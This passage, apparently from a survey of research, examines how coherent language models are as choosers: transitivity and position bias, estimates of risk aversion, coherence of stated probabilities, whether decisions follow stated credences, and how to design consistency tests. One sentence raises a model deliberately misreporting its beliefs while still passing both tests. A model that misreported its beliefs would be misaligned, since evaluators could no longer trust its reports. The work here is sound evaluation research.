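| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

All twelve models scored 1 for dominance. For transitivity, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other eleven scored above 0.95. The transitivity score includes only triples in which the first two choices imply the third, so guessing the third would give 0.5.

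The models did much worse when the options were identical. A score of 0.836 means picking one label about 58% of the time, and a score near 0 means picking the same label almost every time. To remove this bias toward a label or position from their other measures, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders. Suppose A's score is 3 higher than B's when A is the safer investment, and 1 higher when B is. Half the difference between the two gaps, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, measures the preference for the safer investment, and their average, (3 + 1)/2 = 2, measures the preference for the label or position.

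This correction is reasonable for finding what the model responds to apart from position, but it hides how the model chooses. In the example, the model would usually pick A in both orders, and so choose a different investment each time. If three investments were almost equally good, someone who offered *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, and *c* before *a* could get a cycle just because the model favoured whatever came first. The corrected scores could still be transitive. Buchanan and Foster say that picking the same label does no harm when the options are identical, which is true, but it does matter when they are nearly identical.

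A score of 0.122 for the irrelevant option corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to a factor of about 5.6. Such a change doesn't necessarily change the model's usual choice. If its odds of choosing one investment were 1,000 to 1, they would still be about 67 to 1 after falling by a factor of 15. The ranking of investments was therefore much more stable than the strength of the preference. Changes in strength matter most when two options are close.

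Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's aversion to risk. They modeled the value of an investment as *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation, and a larger *β* means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive *β*, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen would tend to choose the second and Ministral the first.

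They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a *β* of 0.0001 or 0.0045, and estimated it as 0.000087 and 0.00456 from choices the model had not seen in training. Both estimates are close to the targets, but they miss by more than the reported sampling error would explain. This is a useful test of the method because researchers rarely know the right answer when they measure preferences. The training also raised the score for identical options above 0.98, so training can reduce the bias towards one label.

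### Reasoning may change the preference itself

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence here is the axiom that people violate in the Allais paradox, not the condition of ignoring an irrelevant third option. Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out reasoning first satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality.

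A model could show the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found without reasoning, yet still fail some of the tasks in *Sparks of Rationality*. Their investments had two numbers each, which made them easy to compare, and they averaged out the effect of order. They also did not test independence over lotteries.

Reasoning may also replace a model's default dislike of risk with a calculation, rather than only help it express a preference it already has. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected money, switching sharply from a guaranteed sum to a gamble once the gamble paid more on average. Buchanan and Foster found that larger Qwen 3 models were averse to risk when they answered immediately. A switch to calculation could explain this difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because the models and tasks were not the same. Always ranking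 lotteries by expected payoff satisfies all four axioms, so the higher scores may mean that the models were calculating expected payoffs. Some tasks also stated a clear goal, and choosing correctly then requires competence at pursuing that goal but no preference of the model's own.

Qwen3-4B strongly favoured betting on a known 50% chance over betting on an unknown mixture with the same expected value, so it did not treat all uncertainty in this way. This preference is compatible with the four axioms, which apply only to lotteries with given probabilities. But if the model avoided the unknown mixture whichever outcome won the prize, it would violate Savage's axioms, as people do in Ellsberg's problem.

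Tak and colleagues also tried to make models emotional. A prompt describing mild fear made Qwen3-4B refuse almost every gamble. Adding a pattern for fear to the network's internal activity had a smaller effect, and the model still gambled more when the payoff was better. Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model's preferences can therefore change drastically between prompts while remaining fairly coherent within each one.

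### Choices in a role

Experiments that assign roles to models support the same conclusion, although their results are less uniform. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but no less averse to risk. Its behaviour changed differently when it gave advice to a teenager. Telling it to be more or less averse to risk had no reliable effect. A model could therefore show one attitude to losses when it invests for someone and another when it advises her.

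Roles may affect consistency as well as tastes. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found much lower compliance with GARP when a prompt made the model a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. If each set of choices came from one role, the role itself must have made the choices less consistent, rather than a mix of characters with different tastes. It may have done so by drawing attention to considerations other than prices and quantities. GPT-3.5's scores had hardly changed with age and gender, so the kind of role seems to matter. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, because it is unclear why different roles should agree.

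A role can also provide a known answer for checking a method. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 24 personas that place different priorities on the model's own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. It compares these intended priorities with the preferences inferred from the model's choices, and includes a control without a persona. A mismatch could mean that the inference was wrong or that the model did not adopt the persona, so this check is weaker than that of Buchanan and Foster, who trained the model on the target preferences.

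### From stated choices to other behaviour

In nearly all these experiments, researchers ask a model what it would prefer, and its answer has no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B". These open answers are still only stated preferences, however.

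*Do LLMs Have Desires?* came closer to testing whether preferences affect actions, and found that models' stated preferences among outcomes did not predict how well the models performed tasks. The two results are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes in much the same way each time it is asked without that ranking affecting how it writes code or summarises a document. To test this, researchers would have to give a model a task in which its actions affect an outcome it has ranked, and check that it understands the connection.

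### Why the results disagree

"Coherent" refers to different conditions in these studies. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into five grades and picks whichever option comes first when two have the same grade. If we average over both orders, its preferences never form a cycle, because outcomes of the same grade tie. It also passes on all of Ajayi and colleagues' curves, as long as better versions never get a lower grade. But it scores 0 for identical options. If it also makes a mistake in one answer out of fifty, most of its curves will fall, while the number of cycles will hardly change.

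A falling curve is consistent with the utility model in *Utility Engineering*. Take an outcome with a mean utility of 1 and a statement with a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, so that a language model chooses the outcome 84% of the time. Suppose an improved version of the outcome has a mean of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, perhaps because it is harder to assess. The model prefers the improved version to the original 56% of the time, but chooses it over the statement only 80% of the time. The curve falls even though the outcome's mean utility has risen. A model can therefore have such utilities and still fail Ajayi and colleagues' test, which sets a stronger condition.

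The disagreement about scale is partly of this kind too. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with very different abilities and counted cycles among outcomes that were mostly far apart in value. Ajayi and colleagues looked for small reversals, and their clearest evidence about size comes from three models in one family. More capable models may avoid gross contradictions without making fine distinctions more reliably. The results from Ajayi and colleagues still count against the broader claim that larger models have more coherent values, unless the larger models' lower scores come from noise. Settling this would require running both tests on the same models and measuring how often each model repeats its answers. The answer could also differ for models released since these experiments, particularly if their developers have trained them for consistency.

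## Testing language models' beliefs and whether choices follow from them

A language model can rank outcomes consistently and still contradict itself about how likely they are. Its choices under uncertainty should depend on both how it ranks outcomes and how likely it thinks they are, so some researchers have tested models' stated probabilities separately, while others have compared those probabilities with the models' choices.

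### A set of bets that wins whatever happens

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. The two numbers should add up to 1. To measure how far off they are, imagine that the model will take either side of any bet at its stated probabilities. A bettor who stakes half a unit against rain wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 if it stays dry and loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 if it rains. If she also stakes half a unit against no rain, she loses 0.25 if it stays dry and wins 0.25 if it rains. Together, the two bets win 0.05 whether or not it rains.

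The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of bets with a guaranteed win exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they fit no probability distribution. If some distribution fits them, every bet at those odds has an expected value of zero under it, so no combination of bets can win in every case. The converse is useful for testing because it means that if no such set of bets exists, the answers are coherent, and no further check on the same answers could show otherwise.

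Andrews measures incoherence by the largest win a bettor could guarantee with stakes that add up to at most 1. A computer can find this amount quickly, and for the two answers about rain it is 0.05. The model doesn't have to want money or be able to receive it, because the bets only measure the contradiction in its answers. The experimenter needs to know how the events are logically related, for example that rain and no rain exclude each other.

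### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherent probabilities can be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who thinks a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and a 0.4 chance of tails.

A model can be well calibrated but incoherent. It is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.6 happen, and likewise for its other probabilities. Suppose that on each of a hundred days a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, which is incoherent because the two add up to more than 1. If it rains on 60 of those days, the answers of 0.6 are perfectly calibrated, but the answers of 0.5 are too high because only 40 days are dry. If the model also gives 0.5 to a hundred other events and 60 of them happen, then 100 of the 200 events it gave 0.5 happen, and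 all its answers are perfectly calibrated.

However, incoherence does guarantee some inaccuracy, because we can always replace incoherent probabilities with coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever happens. For example, if we change probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry.

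### Tests of stated probabilities

Zhu and Griffiths ran an early test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as both or either happening. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, such as

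*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*) − *P*(*A* or *B*), and

*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* without *A*) − *P*(*A* or *B*).

The models showed the same pattern as people. Sums like the first, with equally many terms added and subtracted, tend to be near zero, while sums like the second, with more terms added than subtracted, tend to be above zero. A tendency to move every answer towards 0.5 would explain this. Suppose a model starts from coherent probabilities of 0.3 for *A*, 0.2 for *B* without *A* and 0.5 for *A* or *B*, but reports 0.1 plus 0.8 times each. It answers 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, so the second sum is 0.1 instead of 0. The errors cancel in the first sum, so an experimenter who used only that sum would miss the problem. The larger models in each family deviated less from zero, but none was perfectly coherent.

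In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and his co-authors tested forecasts of logically related events. They also measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee, but in an imagined market where she can change the model's probabilities. She gains the logarithm of the factor by which she raises the probability of what happens. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, she can guarantee a profit of 0.0102, so the model narrowly fails the test, which has a threshold of 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.11 for rain and 0.99 for no rain also add up to 1.1, but they guarantee a profit of about 0.057. According to Andrews, the study found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and more consistent models also made more accurate forecasts.

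The most recent test covers current models and concerns probabilities that depend on something the model has to infer. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records. In one example, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a careful source is right more often than a careless one. The records imply a 0.258 chance that a certain newspaper is careful. The chance that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so overall it must be

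0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that gave the right values for the parts but answered 0.35 directly would have a gap of about 0.2. He also asked some questions in three wordings to see which contradictions persisted when the wording changed.

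| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

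The two most coherent models contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from changes in wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of it, while most of Gemini's would remain. The persistent gaps were estimated from only 83 comparisons per model, and Potash could rule out a persistent gap of zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

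Every model was nearly coherent on simple problems that stated all the numbers. The largest gaps appeared when the records used words such as "usually" and the event depended on several claims being true together. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another wording did, the model's answers were no more coherent.

GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was four times its average gap, so its answers were much more consistent with one another than they were accurate. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the models saw words like "usually" but not the exact numbers Potash attached to them. Still, answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1. We should expect some link between gap and error, because when two ways of reaching the same probability give different answers, at least one must be wrong.

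### Answering the same question again and again

Coherence also limits how a model's probabilities can change over time. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B otherwise, and we then show it its answer and ask again. Its own answer gives it no new evidence about the question, so its probability of answering A should not change on average. It could rise to 0.7 after an A and fall to 0.45 after a B, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. If it fell only to 0.55 after a B, the average would be 0.64, and we could predict that the probability would rise on average. Statisticians call a sequence with no predictable drift a martingale.

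In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the sequence started with a few answers that the model had given independently.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and a second small model, OLMo 3 7B, to make their early probabilities match their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, including on two sets of questions not used in training, but did not reliably improve calibration. With five starting answers, the fine-tuned Llama's calibration error on common-sense questions was 0.067, lower than the original model's 0.107 when asked once. With one starting answer, its error on science questions was 0.194, higher than the original's 0.125.

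The researchers regard the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their own results cast doubt on this. Llama answered 78% of the common-sense questions correctly when asked once. Over a long sequence of answers, its accuracy was only 50%, unless the sequence began with independent answers. The instruction to keep answering seems to have changed the model's answers, so the probabilities may have settled for reasons other than the model's belief. Stability alone doesn't show belief, because a model that always gave every option the same probability would also be stable.

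Other kinds of training have also made models' stated probabilities more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka's test, although they had not trained it for consistency.

### Whether choices follow from stated probabilities

A model could give coherent probabilities but ignore them when it acts. To test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Because nobody knows how bad a model considers a missed diagnosis, they tested two requirements that should hold whatever the model's utilities are.

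The first is that the stated probability should include everything the model's choice reveals about the patient. Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 20 patients and rules it out in the other 80. If 0.3 was its real credence for each patient, illness should be equally common in both groups. If instead 12 of the 20 are ill but only 18 of the 80 are, the model based its choices on information that was missing from its stated probability.

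The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that when both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with those credences could have made exactly those choices. "Nearly rational" allows for chance and some caution. The proof assumes that the agent's utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If they could also depend on the patient's other details, any choices would fit some set of utilities, as happens when we redescribe options without limit.

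The researchers tested four models (Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 with high reasoning, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) on 200 cases from each of four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of the first condition, though often by a small amount. Using the model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Only Llama on infant fever clearly violated the second condition, while nine combinations clearly satisfied it and six were borderline.

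A model could fail the first condition just because it rounds its reports. Suppose it has a credence of 0.25 for half the patients and 0.35 for the rest, reports 0.3 for all of them, and diagnoses only the second group. Its choices then reveal more about its credences than its reports do. Random variation in the reports would have the same effect. A failure therefore shows that the reported number is not exactly the credence behind the choice, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Passing would not prove that the reports are honest either, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated enough model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests.

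They also tested whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law that Potash later used. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when they contradict one another.

Smolin and Wilder allow for imprecise reports by treating a stated probability as one noisy measurement of a credence. For each of 500 cases in three subjects, they collected 16 answers from each model, 13 of them decisions. They found that the best models' stated probabilities were good measurements, since a single one predicted a model's other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did, counting only improvement over chance.

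### Explaining a mismatch

Suppose a model says an event has a probability of 0.6, but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. At that probability, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. The model's real credence may be below 1/3, in which case refusing is sensible. It may believe what it said but dislike losing 1 point more than 1.5 times as much as it likes winning 2. It may also have chosen badly.

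Repeating the question helps identify slips, and changing the description of the decision helps separate the other two explanations. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above 1/3, told it that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it the bet for 2 points. If a model acts in the first two cases but refuses the bet, low credence cannot be the reason, since the event is the same. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. The strongest model they examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. Smolin and Wilder do not call the weaker models' behaviour irrational, because risk aversion could explain it.

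An experimenter could also offer the same bet on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 60 of 100 balls are red. If the model accepts this bet but refuses the original one, the prizes are good enough at a credence of 0.6, so its credence in the original event is probably lower than it said. But the model may just dislike unknown odds, as Tak and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can offer a bet that wins 2 points if the original event does *not* happen. A model that thinks the event unlikely should accept, while one that dislikes unknown odds may refuse this bet too.

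### Choices that fit one set of credences and one utility function

These tests all rely on a model's statements about probabilities. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that can be checked from choices alone. It applies to someone who divides a budget between tickets that each pay 1 unit of money in one state of the world. The choices satisfy the condition exactly when one set of credences and one concave utility function can explain them all. A utility function is concave if each extra unit of money is worth no more than the one before.

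Suppose a model makes two such choices.

| Choice | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

In the first choice, the model could have given up a little of its payout in rain for twice as much in dry weather. It already had more money in rain, so with a concave utility function an extra unit was worth no more to it in rain than in dry weather. Refusing the exchange therefore makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, which means a credence in rain of at least 2/3. In the second choice, rain and dry tickets cost the same and the model bought more dry ones, so its credence in rain must be at most 1/2, which is inconsistent with the first choice.

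The choices do satisfy GARP. The first basket was affordable in the second choice, but the second basket would have cost 20 in the first, when the model spent 12. Some utility function over pairs of payouts therefore explains both choices, but it cannot be an expected utility with fixed credences and a concave utility for money.

Echenique and Saito's condition covers any number of choices and states. We list pairs of payouts, with the larger one first, so that each state and each choice appears equally often among the larger payouts and among the smaller ones. Here the pairs are 5 and 2 from the first choice and 8 and 6 from the second. For each pair, we divide the ticket price for the larger payout by the price for the smaller, then multiply the results. The product must not exceed 1 for any such list. For these pairs it is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so the choices violate the condition.

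A failure still has several possible explanations. If money can be worth different amounts in rain and in dry weather, both choices fit, and we can no longer infer anything from them about the model's credence in rain. A risk-seeking model would not have a concave utility function, and one that avoided unknown odds might not choose according to any single set of credences. One version of Echenique and Saito's condition allows utility to depend on the state, and later economists have developed tests that allow for aversion to unknown odds.

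As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that applied such a test to a language model. In experiments published the following month, Smolin and Wilder asked models for yes-or-no decisions and used stated probabilities to fix the scale of the credences. To apply Echenique and Saito's condition, researchers would have to ask models to divide budgets between states at many different prices. The test could then show whether any credences fit a model's choices, even if its stated probabilities were misleading.

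## Designing a consistency test that a language model could fail

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. An experimenter offers it *a* or *b*, then *a* or *c*, then *b* or *c*, and it picks *a*, *a* and *b*. These choices satisfy transitivity, with *a* at the top and *c* at the bottom, but the ranking comes entirely from the order in which she listed the options. If she repeats each question with the options swapped, the model picks *b*, *c* and *c*, reversing all three choices.

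Some real models come close to this. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines models that judge which of two answers to an instruction is better, and reports that the order of the answers affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements on over 96% of instructions. Asking in both orders and averaging the results reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% for judges with less position bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the averages tended to come out near an even split, so swapping the options exposed its position bias but revealed little preference between the answers.

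### Settling the standard and the conditions in advance

The experimenter should first write down what would count as a failure. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI research. The term can mean an agent that chooses as a person would, one that gets the best outcome, or one that gets a good outcome quickly. Without a stated standard, a critic can always find an axiom the model broke, to which a defender can always reply that the model was pursuing something else.

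The standard also has to allow for choices that vary from run to run. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) considers two standards that do. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires a model that picks *a* over *b* at least half the time, and *b* over *c* at least half the time, to pick *a* over *c* at least half the time. The second, which Regenwetter and his colleagues used for people, allows switching between rankings as long as each is transitive. Majority choices can form a cycle (*a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a*) and still meet the second standard, so the experimenter has to specify which one the test uses.

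*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter condition. If a model picks *a* over *b* 70% of the time and *b* over *c* 80%, it must pick *a* over *c* at least 80% of the time, whereas the weak condition requires only 50%. The researchers estimated how large violations could be by chance and found larger ones in nearly every combination of model and dataset. They conclude that the inconsistencies are not just noise around coherent preferences. That conclusion follows only if the noise is similar for every option, because an option that is harder to assess can lead to violations of the strict condition even when no preferences are circular.

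Next, the experimenter fixes the role, the prompt and the sampling settings, so that a change of character can't explain an inconsistency. Even small changes of role can matter. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models rate the same job applicants' letters while playing a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and the role significantly changed which cultural style the models favoured on three of six dimensions. Buchanan and Foster put each question in a separate session, so that earlier choices couldn't affect later ones. They also kept the temperature at 1. At 0, repeating a question would reveal little about how firm a choice is. The experimenter must also decide how to count answers that are not on the menu, because Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the option labels.

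She then lists which differences are allowed to change the answer and which are not. This applies Broome's rule before the model chooses, not after, so a defender can't redescribe the options once the model has failed. Ajayi and colleagues did some of this when they excluded eight of thirty categories of outcome, including books and sports, because they could not say which direction was better. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the whole plan in advance, as many social scientists do, so that researchers can't pick the format that gives the most striking result.

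### Separating preferences from habits and slips

Showing both orders and randomizing the labels controls for a model's habit of always picking the first option, and paraphrasing controls for subtler habits. In one set of questions about cultural values, *GYROval* (2026) found that the second option was on average longer and more cautiously worded, so a model that tended to choose cautious wording would have seemed to hold particular values. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the numbering of an answer scale, or asking for the words instead of the number, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

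Andrews suggests writing each problem formally first and then describing it in several ways. If the model's answers differ between descriptions, that counts as a violation. This is fair only if the descriptions are equivalent, so someone other than their author should check them before the test.

Repeating each question shows how often the model slips, and so whether slips alone could explain a failure. To find out whether a pass is evidence of the preference, the experimenter also calculates how often choosers without it would pass. Ajayi and colleagues measured how well the level of an outcome predicted held-out choices, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The models averaged 91.8%. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the score fell only to 66.4%, because some of the statements were easy to beat at any level, so the models' score should be compared with 66.4% rather than 50%.

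Finally, the test needs questions whose answers a real preference would predict, such as Ajayi and colleagues' comparisons with improved outcomes. A model with a fixed but arbitrary answer to every pair can avoid cycles by luck, but nothing would lead it to answer these questions correctly. The experimenter should let the model decide which version is the improvement.

### Conditions that use up the evidence

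Many tests check only a few consequences of rationality, so a model can pass them and still be inconsistent in other ways. Andrews proposes using conditions that are necessary and sufficient for some objective to explain the data. For budget choices, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is such a condition. For stated probabilities, the condition is that no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a profit against the model. For choices between pairs, the answers fit a single strict ranking exactly when they contain no cycle, so if a model passes this test, further analysis of the same answers can't rule out every ranking.

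Andrews relies on theorems about finite data because no finite list of choices can violate some of the classical axioms, such as continuity. Since nobody has to know the right answers, a computer can generate many problems, and a second model could search for the ones that the model being tested is most likely to fail.

The guarantee covers only the answers the experimenter has collected. The model that always picks the first option passes Andrews's condition if the experimenter always lists the options in the same order, because the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* explains its three choices. She can catch it only by asking more questions. Andrews also proposes training models to reduce their violations. Passing the test after such training would be weaker evidence about models in general, and a better test would use kinds of problems that were not in the training.

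A model could also pass with terrible aims, since its choices would contain no cycles if it always ranked options by how much they harmed the user. Whether a model passes also depends on the axioms. A model that avoids bets with unknown odds can violate subjective expected utility, but Andrews notes that some people would want this caution in a system facing real uncertainty. Weaker axioms permit this caution, but they also permit more behaviour in general. A failure therefore shows that the model broke a particular standard, and showing that it should have met that standard requires a separate argument.

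### Threats particular to language models

A model may have seen a test and its correct answer in its training data. The story of Linda the bank teller appears in many textbooks, so a model could choose "bank teller" from memory. A researcher can check for this by asking whether Linda is more likely to be (a) a bank teller or (b) a bank teller, a feminist, or both. Option (b) includes every case in (a), so a model that repeats the textbook answer gets it wrong. When testing preferences, it helps to generate new options. Buchanan and Foster built investments from 170 combinations of return and risk, which form 14,365 pairs, too many for all of them to have been discussed in print. But a model may still recognise the type of problem and apply a rule it has learned for it.

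*GYROval* suggests that telltale words let models identify which value a question measures and give the socially desirable answer. This threatens conclusions about what a model prefers more than it threatens the consistency test. When each question is in a separate session, the model can't see its other answers, so it can be consistent only by following something that works like a ranking, even if it ranks answers by how good they sound. To find out whether the model follows the same ranking in its ordinary work, the experimenter needs to include some choices that don't look like a test.

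Forcing a model to choose can hide indifference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from each of eleven countries with saving a person from each of the others. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose the midpoint every time. They conclude that the ranking reported by Mazeika and colleagues may come from the forced format, but they averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates.

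A model may report "no preference" between two rescues because it is indifferent, or because its developers trained it to treat all lives as equal, whatever it does when it has to choose. Adding a small bonus to one rescue can help distinguish these explanations. A model that is indifferent between the rescues should prefer whichever one also saves a dog. If it still reports no preference, it is declining to compare people, and its answer is not evidence of indifference.

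*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured consistency can depend on whether models may answer without picking a side. The researchers let 24 models reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy, and the models did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. When these replies were dropped, the remaining stated preferences agreed better with forced choices in detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers allowed the same replies in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading about how well models' choices match what they say.

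Adding a neutral answer does not fully solve the problem, because *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that allowing ties increased both position bias and intransitivity. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) offers a way to test whether the answer format itself creates an apparent preference. For example, it describes a user who prefers steady returns but is indifferent between bright and muted colours. It then asks the model to report what the description says, to make a forced choice for the user, or to choose from a menu that includes indifference. If the model reports the indifference correctly but keeps picking muted colours when forced to choose, the forced choice has produced a preference that the user does not have.

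What a model chooses in a hypothetical may not match what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that a model told it controls a runaway trolley is still only responding to a story. They gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them carry out the one they picked. When the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models tended to choose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices.

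This is better evidence than a bare statement, because the choice had a consequence and depended on what the work involved. It doesn't show that a model chose in order to avoid the work, since the model could have learned from human writing that people skip boring jobs. Wang and colleagues also randomized the order of the options and corrected for position across all the questions. That is enough to estimate average preferences, but a claim about a particular pair requires testing that pair in both orders.

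### A specimen test with six jobs

Suppose we want to know whether one ranking explains a model's choices among six short jobs, such as sorting surnames, converting temperatures and writing crossword clues. The prompt makes the model an office assistant, and each question starts a new conversation at temperature 1. The model has to do the job it picks. We allow the choice to depend on the kind of job and the number of items in it, but not on order, labels or wording.

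We write two new wordings. One asks which job the assistant would rather do, and the other presents the jobs as the next two in a queue and tells the assistant to take one. Jobs with longer descriptions in one wording have shorter descriptions in the other. Each pair of jobs appears 24 times, six times in each combination of order and wording, with random letters labeling the jobs.

| Questions | Pairs | Choices | Purpose |
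|---|---|---|---|
| Each job in two lengths | 6 | 144 | Find which length the model prefers |
| Every pair of jobs, in the less preferred lengths | 15 | 360 | See whether a ranking fits |
| The chosen job in its preferred length, against the rejected job | 15 | 360 | Test answers that the ranking predicts |
| Each job against itself | 6 | 144 | Measure position bias |
| Every pair of jobs, with "either" as a third answer | 15 | 360 | Look for indifference |

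This makes 1,368 choices, which is affordable, as Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 on all their calls to 20 models.

We call a pair settled if the model picks the same option at least 17 times out of 24. To pass the ranking test, the model must settle all 15 pairs of jobs, and its choices must not form a cycle. To pass the full test, it must also settle the six choices of length and pick the improved job at least 17 times in each of the 15 predicted choices. The table compares these tests with a naive one that presents each pair once, in a fixed order and wording. Choosers make no slips unless they are described as slipping, and 0% means less than 0.1%.

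| Chooser | Passes naive test | Passes ranking test | Passes full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has one ranking and slips in 1 answer in 10 | 37% | 98% | 94% |
| Tosses a coin | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the shorter description | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Has a fixed but arbitrary answer for each pair | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Sorts the jobs into three grades of two, with arbitrary answers within a grade | 100% | 100% | 13% |
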